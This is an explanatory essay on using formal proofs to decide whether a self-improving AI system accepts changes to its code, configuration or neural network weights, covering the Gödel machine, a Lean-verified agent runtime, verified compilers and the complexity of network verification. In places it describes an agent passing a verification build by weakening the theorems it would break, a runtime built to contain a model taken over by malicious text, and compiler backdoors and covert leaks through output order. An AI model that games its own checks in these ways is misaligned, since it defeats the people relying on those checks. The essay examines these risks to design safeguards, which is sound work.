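# Per-change formal checking and self-modification of neural network weights

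## Formal acceptance, and why weights are said to fall outside it

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself, or of its successor, to do its work better. Most such systems today consist of a neural network, usually a large language model, and a harness, the ordinary software that calls the model, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Engineers mostly run tests to decide whether to accept a change. A stricter rule would accept a change only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement. Some systems already apply this rule to code. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon in which a change that breaks a proved property does not build. Some people argue that the rule can never extend to the network itself, because nobody can state what a retrained network ought to output.

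### What a self-improving system can change

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-modifications into four layers: the prompt, the memory and stored skills, the weights, and the code of the harness. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides them slightly differently, into model, context, tools and architecture. For proof, a coarser division matters more, between weights and symbolic artifacts, which are changes written in a language with defined meaning, such as code or a typed configuration file. A prompt in plain English fits neither category well, because anyone can read it but its effect depends on the model that receives it.

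An agent might answer questions about a large archive of documents using a search routine in its harness, which finds passages containing the words of a query, and a language model, which reads those passages and writes the answer. If the answers are too often wrong, the agent can patch the search routine, for example by replacing a slow scan of the archive with an index so that it has time for more searches per question. Or it can fine-tune the model on past questions paired with good answers.

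Some existing systems can change both an agent's harness and its weights, including *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) and *Evo$^2$* (2026). In SIA, a language model reads the log of each run and then either rewrites the harness of a second agent or trains that agent's model. On one benchmark, the agent must pick the right charge out of 191 for Chinese criminal cases. Rewriting the harness raised accuracy by 36.5 percentage points, to 50.0%, and then progress stalled. Training the weights raised it to 70.1%. SIA uses scores to guide the whole process and requires no proofs. If it had used a gate that could pass only harness changes, the agent would have stayed at 50%.

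Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Each layer of a simple network takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of weights *A*, adds a list of weights *b*, and applies a fixed function *f* to the result, so that it computes *f*(*Ax* + *b*). The network is a chain of such layers. A weight change alters the numbers used in this arithmetic but not the program that carries it out, whereas a patch to the search routine alters instructions.

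Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data or rewards. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score on the training examples, and nobody picks the final numbers. Hebbar and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. A weight edit is a direct, computed change to chosen weights, made without a full training run. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) lists several ways to change weights directly. Task arithmetic adds or subtracts the difference between a fine-tuned network's weights and the original ones. ROME changes a single fact stored in a language model by adding the product of two vectors to one of its matrices. In weight-space programming, a language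 model writes a network's weights from a plain-language description.

### The parts of a formal gate

A formal gate is a procedure that accepts a change only if a proof shows that the change meets a specification. It needs an object, a specification and a checker.

The object is whatever was changed, in the exact form in which it will run. For the archive agent, it is the text of the new search routine. The specification is a precise statement of what the object must do. For the routine, it could require that for every archive and query, the result contains all passages in which every word of the query occurs, and no others. The checker is a program that takes the object, the specification and a proposed proof, and confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one may take ingenuity and a great deal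 of computing, so the agent can supply the proof itself even if nobody trusts the agent.

Such a gate guarantees only what the specification covers. Unless the specification also restricts running time and network access, the gate could accept a patched routine that satisfies the sentence above but takes an hour per query or sends a copy of each query to a third party.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) define soundness and completeness for a gate that requires each change to be a genuine improvement over the current system. More generally, a gate is sound if it never accepts a change that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects a change that meets it. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. Moser and colleagues also prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs,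 a limit that applies to code as much as to weights.

An empirical gate instead accepts a change based on test results. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso distinguish program verifiers, which look for a proof that a property holds on all inputs, from testers, which look for an input on which it fails. The new search routine may return the right passages for a thousand stored queries, but it could still fail on a query with an accented letter.

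Two toy networks in Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, show the gap. Each has two inputs, three inner units and one output. The first has only 1, 0 and −1 as weights, and it computes max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0) + *x*₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The proof takes one line for each case. If *x*₁ is larger, the expression equals *x*₁, and otherwise it equals *x*₂. The second network has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 on the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 on 4 and 9. If someone guessed that it also computes the maximum, and allowed an error of 0.1, it would pass both tests. But on 4 and 93 it returns 92.79, which is off by 0.21.

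When a network has few enough possible inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) ran a small network for 8-bit arithmetic and logic on all 327,680 of its inputs, and showed separately that rounding could not alter the results. Language models have too many possible inputs to test this way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ different prompts that are only ten pieces long.

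*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that falls between a proof and an ordinary test. The gate compares a candidate with the current version on freshly sampled examples, and accepts the candidate only on evidence that would be improbable if it were no better. The scheme divides a fixed allowance for error among all the decisions the system will ever make, which limits the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, provided the tests' assumptions hold. However, a certificate for one frozen set of weights covers only the average score over a declared distribution of examples. It can be correct even if the network fails badly on a rare input, and it does not carry over to another run of the same training procedure.

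### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a self-improving system whose changes must pass a formal check is theoretical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose entire changeable state is one string of bits, *s*. The string contains the machine's program, which consists of a problem solver that acts on the outside world and a proof searcher.

The proof searcher starts from axioms stored in the program. They describe

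- the hardware, that is, how each instruction changes *s*;
- the rewards and costs that follow from inputs, outputs and computing time;
- whatever is known about the environment, which may be no more than a family of probability distributions;
- the initial program itself;
- a utility function *u*, for example the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

The ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability complete the list. From these the searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewriting program, called *switchprog*, and a proof. It can lengthen a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed piece of the machine's own memory. An invalid step therefore cannot get in. The search continues until the last line of a proof has the form of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

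$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

Here *Env* is the state of the environment, *t*₁ is a moment in the near future, and ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". The formula means that handing control to *switchprog* at *t*₁ yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. If enough time remains before *t*₁, the machine sets the bit and runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

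The right-hand side of the inequality is demanding because keeping the current program lets the search continue, so the utility of keeping it already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. From this Schmidhuber derives that any rewrite the machine carries out is the best available one, given the utility function and consistent axioms. However, the machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, later studied a closely related agent that approves a self-modification only if there is a proof that it is, in a defined sense, safe. They warn that if the agent's way of reasoning about its successors is chosen carelessly, it can be unable to approve even obviously good changes.

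Schmidhuber's formalism covers network weights, because *switchprog* may rewrite any part of *s* except areas that the hardware reserves, such as the clock, and weights are stored in memory like any other numbers. He lists learning methods for recurrent neural networks among those that could supply the machine's initial problem solver. But his examples of possible self-improvements range from a different division of computing time to new hardware, and he does not work through a proof about a trained network.

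For every change, the machine must prove the same statement, that utility will be higher, so it does not need a definition of correct outputs. For the archive agent's fine-tuned model, the proof would require axioms strong enough to derive something about the questions people will ask and the reward the new answers will earn. Wu and colleagues think the practical difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof for a complex learning system, and they see no conflict between formal reasoning and an uncertain world. Zhang and colleagues observe that builders of working systems no longer demand proof and rely on statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

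### The argument and its two readings

The argument against formal gates for weights concerns the more modest kind of gate, which checks a change against a specification of what the changed part must do. The argument has three premises.

1. A formal gate accepts a change only on a proof, and a proof needs a statement to prove.
2. Code can carry such a statement, because someone can write down precisely what the code must do.
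3. A weight change comes with no statement of what the network should output.
4. Therefore no formal gate can judge a weight change.

The first premise follows from the definition of a formal gate. The second is only that code *can* have a specification. Plenty of code has none, and someone then has to write one. For a patch, the old version can often serve as the specification. The indexed search, for example, must return the same passages as the slow scan did for every query. Readability is a separate advantage of code, because a person can read a program closely and still have no statement to prove about it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that people can inspect code and instructions directly and compare versions, while tracing a difference in behaviour between two saved sets of weights can take additional controlled experiments.

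Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. Mangal and colleagues nearly state it when they write that neural networks "are used exactly when such logical correctness specifications are unavailable". Developers instead have examples of inputs paired with desired outputs. Bollig makes the same point with a classifier of animal photographs. To prove it correct, someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog and which show a cat, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Similarly, the archive agent's training data give a good answer to each past question but don't specify what the model should write in reply to a new one.

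Both sources add that people can write partial specifications for a network, which constrain its outputs without defining the right one. The standard example is robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines a network *f* as robust around an input *x̂* if every input *x* within a distance ε of *x̂* gives an output within δ of *f*(*x̂*). A classifier that labels every photograph a dog is perfectly robust, though often wrong. Another example is fairness, in the sense that a credit decision does not depend on sensitive features of the applicant. The third premise, even if true, therefore covers only full specifications of correct output, while the conclusion covers every formal gate. People who say that weights "cannot" pass a formal gate may mean either of two things, depending on how they treat partial specifications.

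The strong reading, that nobody can prove anything about weights, does not hold for small networks. Bollig's proof for a network that computes a maximum took two lines. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of 15 small networks correct on every input of a stated domain, which in one case contained 10¹⁶ inputs. A language model had written those networks' weights from a specification, so the statement to prove existed before the weights did. Fine-tuning usually offers no such starting point, but one proved property of one fine-tuned network would be enough to refute the strong reading. For large language models, *BEAVER* (2025) reports that experts generally consider sound verification infeasible because of scale. It disputes this view by computing guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has some checkable property.

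The weak reading is compatible with such proofs, but holds that nothing anyone has proved, or is likely to prove, about a weight change settles whether the change is safe or good. Someone might prove that the archive agent's new model keeps its answer when a query contains a spelling mistake, and still not know whether the answers are true. Refuting the weak reading would take a proof against a specification so close to what people want from the model that they would install the new weights on the proof alone. The same standard applies to the patched search routine, because its specification may also omit something that matters. The weak reading therefore distinguishes weights from code only if specifications for code come closer to what people want than specifications for weights do.

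## Working systems that check changes to code and configuration

Formal checks on code predate language models. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from someone it does not trust. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, which sets rules such as which memory a program may read. The program's author sends the machine code with a proof that it obeys the policy. Both sides use the same procedure to derive a logical formula from the code, and if the formula is true, the code is safe. The author proves the formula, and the receiver uses a short program to check the proof once, before the code first runs. The code then runs at full speed with no further checks. If someone tampers with the code, the proof will normally fail. If altered code and an altered proof still pass, the altered code is also safe.

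Necula's worked example is a hand-written assembly routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only valid memory and return an integer. The integer need not be the sum, so a routine that returned zero for every list would also pass. In an earlier paper on the method, Necula and Lee considered generating the proofs to be its main practical difficulty, but language models can now do much of that work.

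### An agent runtime that checks its own extensions

Amazon's agent runtime L3M and the tools that agents add to it are written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Eisenach and colleagues can therefore prove theorems about the code that runs, rather than about a separate model of it.

A human first writes a grant, which lists what an agent may do, such as which network hosts it may contact. At startup, L3M turns each permission into a token, a value that a program must supply whenever it accesses files, the network or another process. A tool without a network token cannot express a network request.

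Suppose an agent often has to collect the comments marked "TODO" from every file in a project. Passing each file through the model is slow, so the agent writes a Lean program for the job and saves it. When the agent next starts, L3M puts the file through three checks:

1. The file must be a single expression, without certain risky constructs. L3M checks this before Lean processes the file, because processing Lean source can itself run code. It then rejects unsafe operations, any attempt to build a token, and any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. This also rules out `sorry`, the keyword that lets a Lean programmer leave a proof unfinished.
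2. The program must declare which kinds of access it uses, out of eleven on offer. The declaration is part of the program's type. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access fails type checking, just as a program would if it tried to add a number to a word.
3. L3M offers the program to the model only if the agent's own tokens cover everything declared.

The comment collector declares only that it reads files, so it is added to the agent's tools and runs without review. It cannot access anything that the agent could not already access.

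Changes to L3M's own source face a different test. The theorems are part of the build, so if a change makes one of them false, L3M no longer builds. These are the main ones:

| What the theorem guarantees | What stays trusted or unproved |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's directories. | The theorem covers only the text of the path. L3M has to catch symbolic links, which redirect one path to another, while the tool runs. |
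| A new agent never gets more authority than the agent that created it, and no agent can grant itself anything. | A human can widen a grant later, and the theorem does not extend to that. |
| L3M creates a token at startup only for a permission in the grant. | Build checks, with no theorem behind them, stop programs from forging tokens. |
| When an agent lends part of its budget to others, the loans plus what it keeps never exceed its limit. | This covers a single round of lending. Later loans and repayments need a further proof. |
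| A program that L3M admits uses only permitted building blocks. | This covers the blocks that the program names directly. Lean's processing of the source stays trusted, as does the code that carries out the operations. |
| By default, every action that L3M cannot undo and that no token limits goes to review. | The reviewer is another language model, which can misjudge the action. |
| L3M can restore a file to exactly what it contained before a recorded edit. | The proof assumes that Git, the version-control program, returns the bytes it stored. |

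All of this also depends on a trusted base that includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files and the Linux kernel.

While proving the theorem on authority, Eisenach and colleagues found that an agent just one level below the root of a tree can exceed the grant stored for the root agent. This happens because each child also receives rights to its parent's branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list. Readers of the code could easily have missed this, since it seems obvious that the root's stored grant limits every agent in the tree. Eisenach and colleagues proved a corrected bound and recorded the counterexample to the simple one.

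They make no claim about a whole session. They argue that the separate checks together make the runtime safe, but they have not proved this, nor have they proved that malicious source code cannot affect the computer while Lean loads it. None of the theorems establishes that a patch is correct.

A bigger gap for self-improvement is that a change can pass the build by rewriting a theorem it would otherwise break. An agent told to improve L3M could weaken a theorem's statement or add a convenient assumption, and the build would still succeed. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than the optimising agent to hold the specification and judge every candidate against it, including the assumptions that the candidate's proofs use. The same precaution applies to any formal gate whose specification is a file that the system can edit.

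### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and it is about the best case for a formal gate. Its correctness condition is clear: the machine code must do what the source program does. If *C* is the compiler, then for every program *P* and every input *x*,

$$\mathrm{run}(C(P),\,x) = \mathrm{run}(P,\,x)$$

Compilers have also undergone a limited kind of self-modification for decades. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates and then compile each new version with the previous one.

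Suppose that someone has proved that the source text *S* describes a correct compiler, and that the running compiler, *C*₀, behaves as *S* describes. Running *C*₀ on *S* produces a new compiler, *C*₁. Because *C*₀ is correct, *C*₁ also behaves as *S* describes, so it is correct too. The same step leads from *C*₁ to *C*₂ and, by induction, to every later generation, so the one theorem about *S* covers them all.

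If the compiler always gives the same output for the same source, *C*₂ is identical to *C*₁ and nothing improves. A compiler that searches for fast machine code under a time limit could improve with each generation, because each would run faster and so get further in its search. Verified compilers have done little of this searching so far. An agent might also edit *S*, for example to add an optimisation. It would then have to prove the new source correct, but the statement to prove would be the same.

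CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot compile itself, because it compiles C and its developers wrote it in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. CakeML, another verified compiler, does compile itself.

The induction also needs a base case. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and inserts the code that does this whenever it compiles a compiler. Its author can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and every later generation of the compiler will still contain it. A proof about *S* alone would not rule this out, so the theorem does so only if someone has also shown that the running machine code *C*₀ matches *S*.

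Even a correct compiler can cause harm that its specification does not cover. One source is nondeterminism, where a specification allows several outputs and the program chooses among them. For example, the specification for the archive agent's search routine determines which passages the result must contain, but not their order. Ten passages can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so a patched routine could use the order to pass on almost 22 bits about another user's queries while every result still met the specification. Requiring a fixed order solves the problem for a search routine. It is harder to solve for a compiler, because many different machine-code programs behave alike and an optimiser has to be free to choose among them. A compiler shared by many customers could leak one customer's code to another through that choice.

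Side channels can also leak information. Even if the specification fixes a program's output completely, the time the program takes to answer may depend on someone else's data. Even if the total time is constant, the timing of its writes to memory may reveal something to another program on the same machine. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks on processors exploited leaks of this general sort. Researchers have proved that some compilers add no timing leaks, by requiring each run of the compiler to settle on one deterministic behaviour and letting only non-secret data influence which one. These proofs cover only the leaks that someone thought to describe.

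### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about software that was not designed for verification. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts them at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A program checks the proofs, so people don't have to read them, but they do need to understand the statements being proved.

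Those statements came from existing tests. The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzzes open-source software, feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and establish that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on inputs under 64 MB. Fuzzing could never try all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

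The approach does not require specifying what each library should do, because a crash is a fault in almost any program. Its main limit is that it can miss incorrect output. For example, an image decoder that turned every file into a black square would pass unless an assertion in the test checked the picture. The guarantee covers only the entry points, and other software may call a library in ways that no fuzz test does. It also holds only within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, whereas most phones and laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code.

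When the old version of a program serves as the specification, a tool can write the statement to prove. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes such a tool for Rocq programs. The tool generates a theorem from the source that any valid translation must satisfy, then grades a model's translation and proof against it. In a test on a textbook with 1,276 formal statements, models translated 97% of them, with proofs, on their own. People then solved six especially hard ones in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would otherwise have taken three person-months.

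If a change is meant to add new behaviour, someone has to specify that behaviour. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this step has become the bottleneck because proofs have become easier to produce. They discuss a case close to self-modification, in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. He got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but object that such a run does not establish that the code is correct. A checked proof covers only the formal model and specification it was written for, and here an AI had produced those as well. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, likewise warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean very different things by "formally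 verified".

### Proving that a change is an improvement

A system could pass all of these checks and still get steadily worse. The compiler theorem holds even for a new version that is ten times slower, and L3M will accept a tool that is safe but useless. The Gödel machine would require a proof of higher utility before each change, but the working systems prove only that a change doesn't cause a particular kind of harm, and any benefit has to be measured.

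CryptOpt, a tool that speeds up cryptographic code, starts from a program produced by a verified compiler called Fiat Cryptography. It makes small random changes to the machine code, such as reordering instructions, runs each variant on the actual processor and keeps the fastest. A checker then proves that this variant computes the same mathematical function as the original program. The checker has itself been proved correct, so nobody has to trust the search. The limit that Moser and colleagues proved for arbitrary programs matters little here, because the developers designed the search and the checker together so that valid variants should always pass. On some processors the results set speed records, though speed is easy to measure and the function to compute never changes.

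For most agents, improvement means succeeding at more tasks, which is much harder to define precisely. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proves theorems in Lean and rewrites its own workflow, prompts and tools. Lean checks every proof, so the agent cannot fake a success. However, the system does not formally check the rewrites. New agent code must pass basic tests that it runs and returns output in the right format, and its measured score then determines how often the system builds on it. The first agent solved 12.7% of 244 held-out problems, and the best agent after 15 generations solved 45.1%. Performance on these problems did not rise steadily, because the system selected agents by their score on a different set.

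Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. When they limited agents to actions that L3M could undo or that a token bounded, the agents solved 27.0% of the tasks if they could add their own programs and 24.3% if they could not. With an ordinary command shell and no review, they solved 41.7%. The theorems hold in all three cases, and they would still hold if self-written programs had led the agents to solve fewer tasks.

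The archive agent's indexed search has the same limit. No proof about the routine establishes that the answers improve, because that depends on what the language model does with the extra searches.

### Prompts and rules in plain language

People can read a prompt as they read code, but nothing defines what a sentence does to a model the way a programming language defines what a line of code does. The rule "confirm the total before paying" might make one model more careful and make another ask for confirmation repeatedly. A gate could prove facts about the prompt's text, such as that it is under a thousand words or contains a required line. Proving that the rule reduces wrong payments would require a theorem about the network's outputs in every situation where the rule might be in its context.

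L3M doesn't attempt this. An agent may freely edit its own copy of the files that make up its prompt, but only a human can publish changes to the shared version. For safety, Eisenach and colleagues rely on the tokens. They assume that a malicious text has already taken over the model and ask what the model could then do. Their theorems hold whatever the model requests, so they would still hold after a change of weights, much as a formal contract on a model's outputs would. The theorems limit the damage from a bad prompt but don't identify which prompts are bad.

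In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own rules and found that bad rules are common. They ran four language models on three benchmarks of computer and customer-service tasks. When an agent's scores stalled or dropped, it could write a new rule in plain language, while its weights stayed fixed. A gate that the agent could not edit then decided whether to keep the rule. Where possible, the gate replayed up to three recorded sessions with the failure in question and up to two "protected" sessions in which something had gone well. It kept the rule if the target score rose by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score in any replayed session fell by 0.05 or more.

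The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay rejected 383 rules, of which 211 (55%) fixed their target failure but damaged behaviour that had worked before. A gate that checked only for the target fix would have accepted all 211. They made up about a quarter of all the rules that replay accepted or rejected.

The figure could err in either direction. With at most two protected sessions per rule, the gate must have missed some damage. Agents also behave a little differently on every run, so some drops just over the limit may have been chance, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a repeated replay would give the same result. They call their test "a bounded empirical procedure", and it is entirely empirical, even though each rule it tests is a few lines of readable text. On one benchmark, replay was impossible, so the gate could only check whether the failure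 came back in the next three sessions, and it rejected nothing.

Agents with the harness scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that kept every rule, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from the gate.

Rules that had each passed could also do harm together. GPT-5.6 Luna began a series of app-based tasks 0.017 points ahead of the same model without the harness. By the last quarter of the tasks it was 0.016 points behind, and its active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the model may have attended less to each as the list grew; the data don't show which. L3M checks a new program using only that program and the agent's tokens, and adding programs doesn't loosen the limits on what earlier ones can reach. Tayebati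 and colleagues, by contrast, had to retest the whole set of rules. The retest still missed the decline because it covered only recorded failures and looked for drops of 0.05 or more in single cases, while the loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.

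## Theory: what is missing when the change is to weights

Proofs are already used to decide whether to accept some code changes, but they are seldom used to decide whether to accept new weights. One possible explanation is that questions about what a network does are undecidable, so no procedure can answer all of them. Another is that procedures exist but take too long. Networks might also lack the internal structure that keeps proofs about code short, or they might have no specification to meet. Undecidability and running time have the most mathematical support, but most of that mathematics applies equally to code.

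### Undecidability

In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever contacts a third party. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, which is easy to check.

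Gates for code get around the theorem by checking the program's text for a property that guarantees the behaviour. Amazon's runtime L3M rejects a program that contains an undeclared network call, even if that call could never run. Such a gate can be sound, but it is not complete, because it rejects some harmless programs. This matters little in practice, since an agent can usually rewrite a harmless program until it passes.

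Moser and colleagues prove a related theorem for self-improvement. They treat an agent's weights and code together as one program and give it a score that depends only on what the program does. In their simplest example, the score *J*(*p*) is 1 if program *p* eventually stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate *V* takes the current agent *p* and a candidate *q* as input, and always stops and outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Their first theorem is that no gate accepts every candidate that scores higher than the current agent and rejects all others.

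The proof constructs a candidate that makes any verdict wrong. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate *q* runs the gate on itself and outputs the opposite of the verdict:

$$q(0)=1-V(p,q)$$

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. The candidate can run the gate on itself because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own full text as data. The same argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as one program can score higher than another.

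Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed current agent, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also rule out several workarounds. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time cannot exist either, because a slower deterministic gate could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. It also doesn't help to ask only for a search procedure that finds some improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one.

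The guarantees hold again if the score counts only what happens within a time limit. Suppose the gate checks a fixed number of candidates, and a candidate succeeds only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. The gate can then measure every score exactly by running the programs. The troublesome candidate now fails because it has to run the whole gate, which runs programs for up to *T* steps each, so it cannot finish in time.

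However, a gate that is perfect by this measure can approve a steady decline. Moser and colleagues construct a family of examples, including one with ten tasks. The first agent solves all ten but takes too long on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another. After one update, the measured score is 1 and the true score is 9. After five, both are 5. The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises each time. It misses the losses because the broken solutions were already too slow to count. No candidate tries to deceive the gate. Occasional retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the decline.

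A gate can also keep the original score, with no time limit, and require a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list every provable improvement by working through all possible proofs, but it cannot list every real one, because an agent may score 0 by running forever, and no general method can confirm that a program will never stop.

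The theorems apply to whole agents, whether the change is to the weights or the code. The candidate in the proof has to run the gate, which is easier to arrange in a patched harness than in new weights. A simple network on its own is easier to analyse than most programs, because it performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and then stops. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that even transformers, the type of network behind language models, are not Turing-complete if they calculate with finite precision, so they cannot carry out every computation that an ordinary program can. A harness that lets the model write and run code removes this limit, but the undecidability then comes from the code.

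*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. No algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita infers that automatic certification can last only for systems that have stopped changing what they do. But a gate can work without predicting what a system will become, by checking each successor when it is proposed and rejecting any that lacks a proof. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time.

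### Complexity

Much of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum *z* of their inputs and output max(*z*, 0). Bollig proves that an algorithm can settle any statement about a fixed network of this kind, provided the statement uses only linear inequalities and ordinary logic, even though the inputs range over infinitely many real numbers. The method translates the whole network into one long formula of linear arithmetic, for which a decision procedure exists. The practical question for a fixed network is therefore how long verification takes.

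The simplest way to verify a ReLU network is to split the problem into cases. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. Each case assumes one particular combination of active and inactive units. Within a case the network is a linear function, and a fast standard method called linear programming can determine whether any input leads to a forbidden output. If *n* units could be in either state, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. For *n* = 50,

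$$2^{50} = 1{,}125{,}899{,}906{,}842{,}624 \approx 10^{15}$$

A computer that solved a million cases a second would need about 36 years. Ten more undecided units would raise this to more than 36,000 years.

Often only a small fraction of a network's units are undecided. In Bollig's small network for finding the larger of two numbers, the three ReLU units receive the sums *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ and −*x*₂, and the network adds the first two units' outputs and subtracts the third's. If *x*₁ lies between 5 and 6 and *x*₂ between 1 and 2, the first two sums are always positive and the third is always negative. That leaves a single case, in which the output is (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂ − 0 = *x*₁, the correct answer. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, all three units are undecided and there are eight cases. Proofs about small regions of inputs therefore tend to be much shorter than proofs about large ones.

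Verifiers use this and many other shortcuts, but probably no shortcut works for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, prove NP-completeness for the question of whether any input in one region leads to an output in another, where linear inequalities define both regions. If such an input exists, it is itself a short proof that the answer is yes. But a method that always answered quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

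Their proof turns one of these problems, satisfiability, into a network. A satisfiability puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". To solve it, one must find a choice of true and false for the letters that makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit is enough for the clause "A or B or C":

$$1-\max(1-a-b-c,\;0)$$

This is 0 if *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, so its output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Further units ensure that each input is exactly 0 or 1. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues mistakenly allowed values in between, and Sälzer and Lange corrected it. They also show that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single layer of ReLU units, and for networks whose weights take only three different values.

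However, the same puzzle is also a one-line program that takes the letters as inputs and returns whether all the clauses are true. Finding out whether that program can ever return "true" is just as hard. In the worst case, then, even very short programs are as hard to verify as networks. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) studies an agent that repairs tiny programs built from AND, OR and XOR operations, and checks each program against the complete table of right answers. With eight inputs the table has 256 rows, and every further input would double it.

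Verifying code is feasible because whoever writes it can avoid the programs that are hardest to verify. A programmer or a language model usually has a reason to think that the code works, and the proof is a formal version of that reason. Training adjusts weights to improve a score without producing any such reason to think that the network works.

The theoretical results are worse for transformers. Sälzer and Lange assume a fixed number of inputs, while a language model reads texts of different lengths. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) notes that verification is decidable for networks with a fixed number of inputs but not for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) states that almost all formal questions are undecidable for transformers that have both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output.

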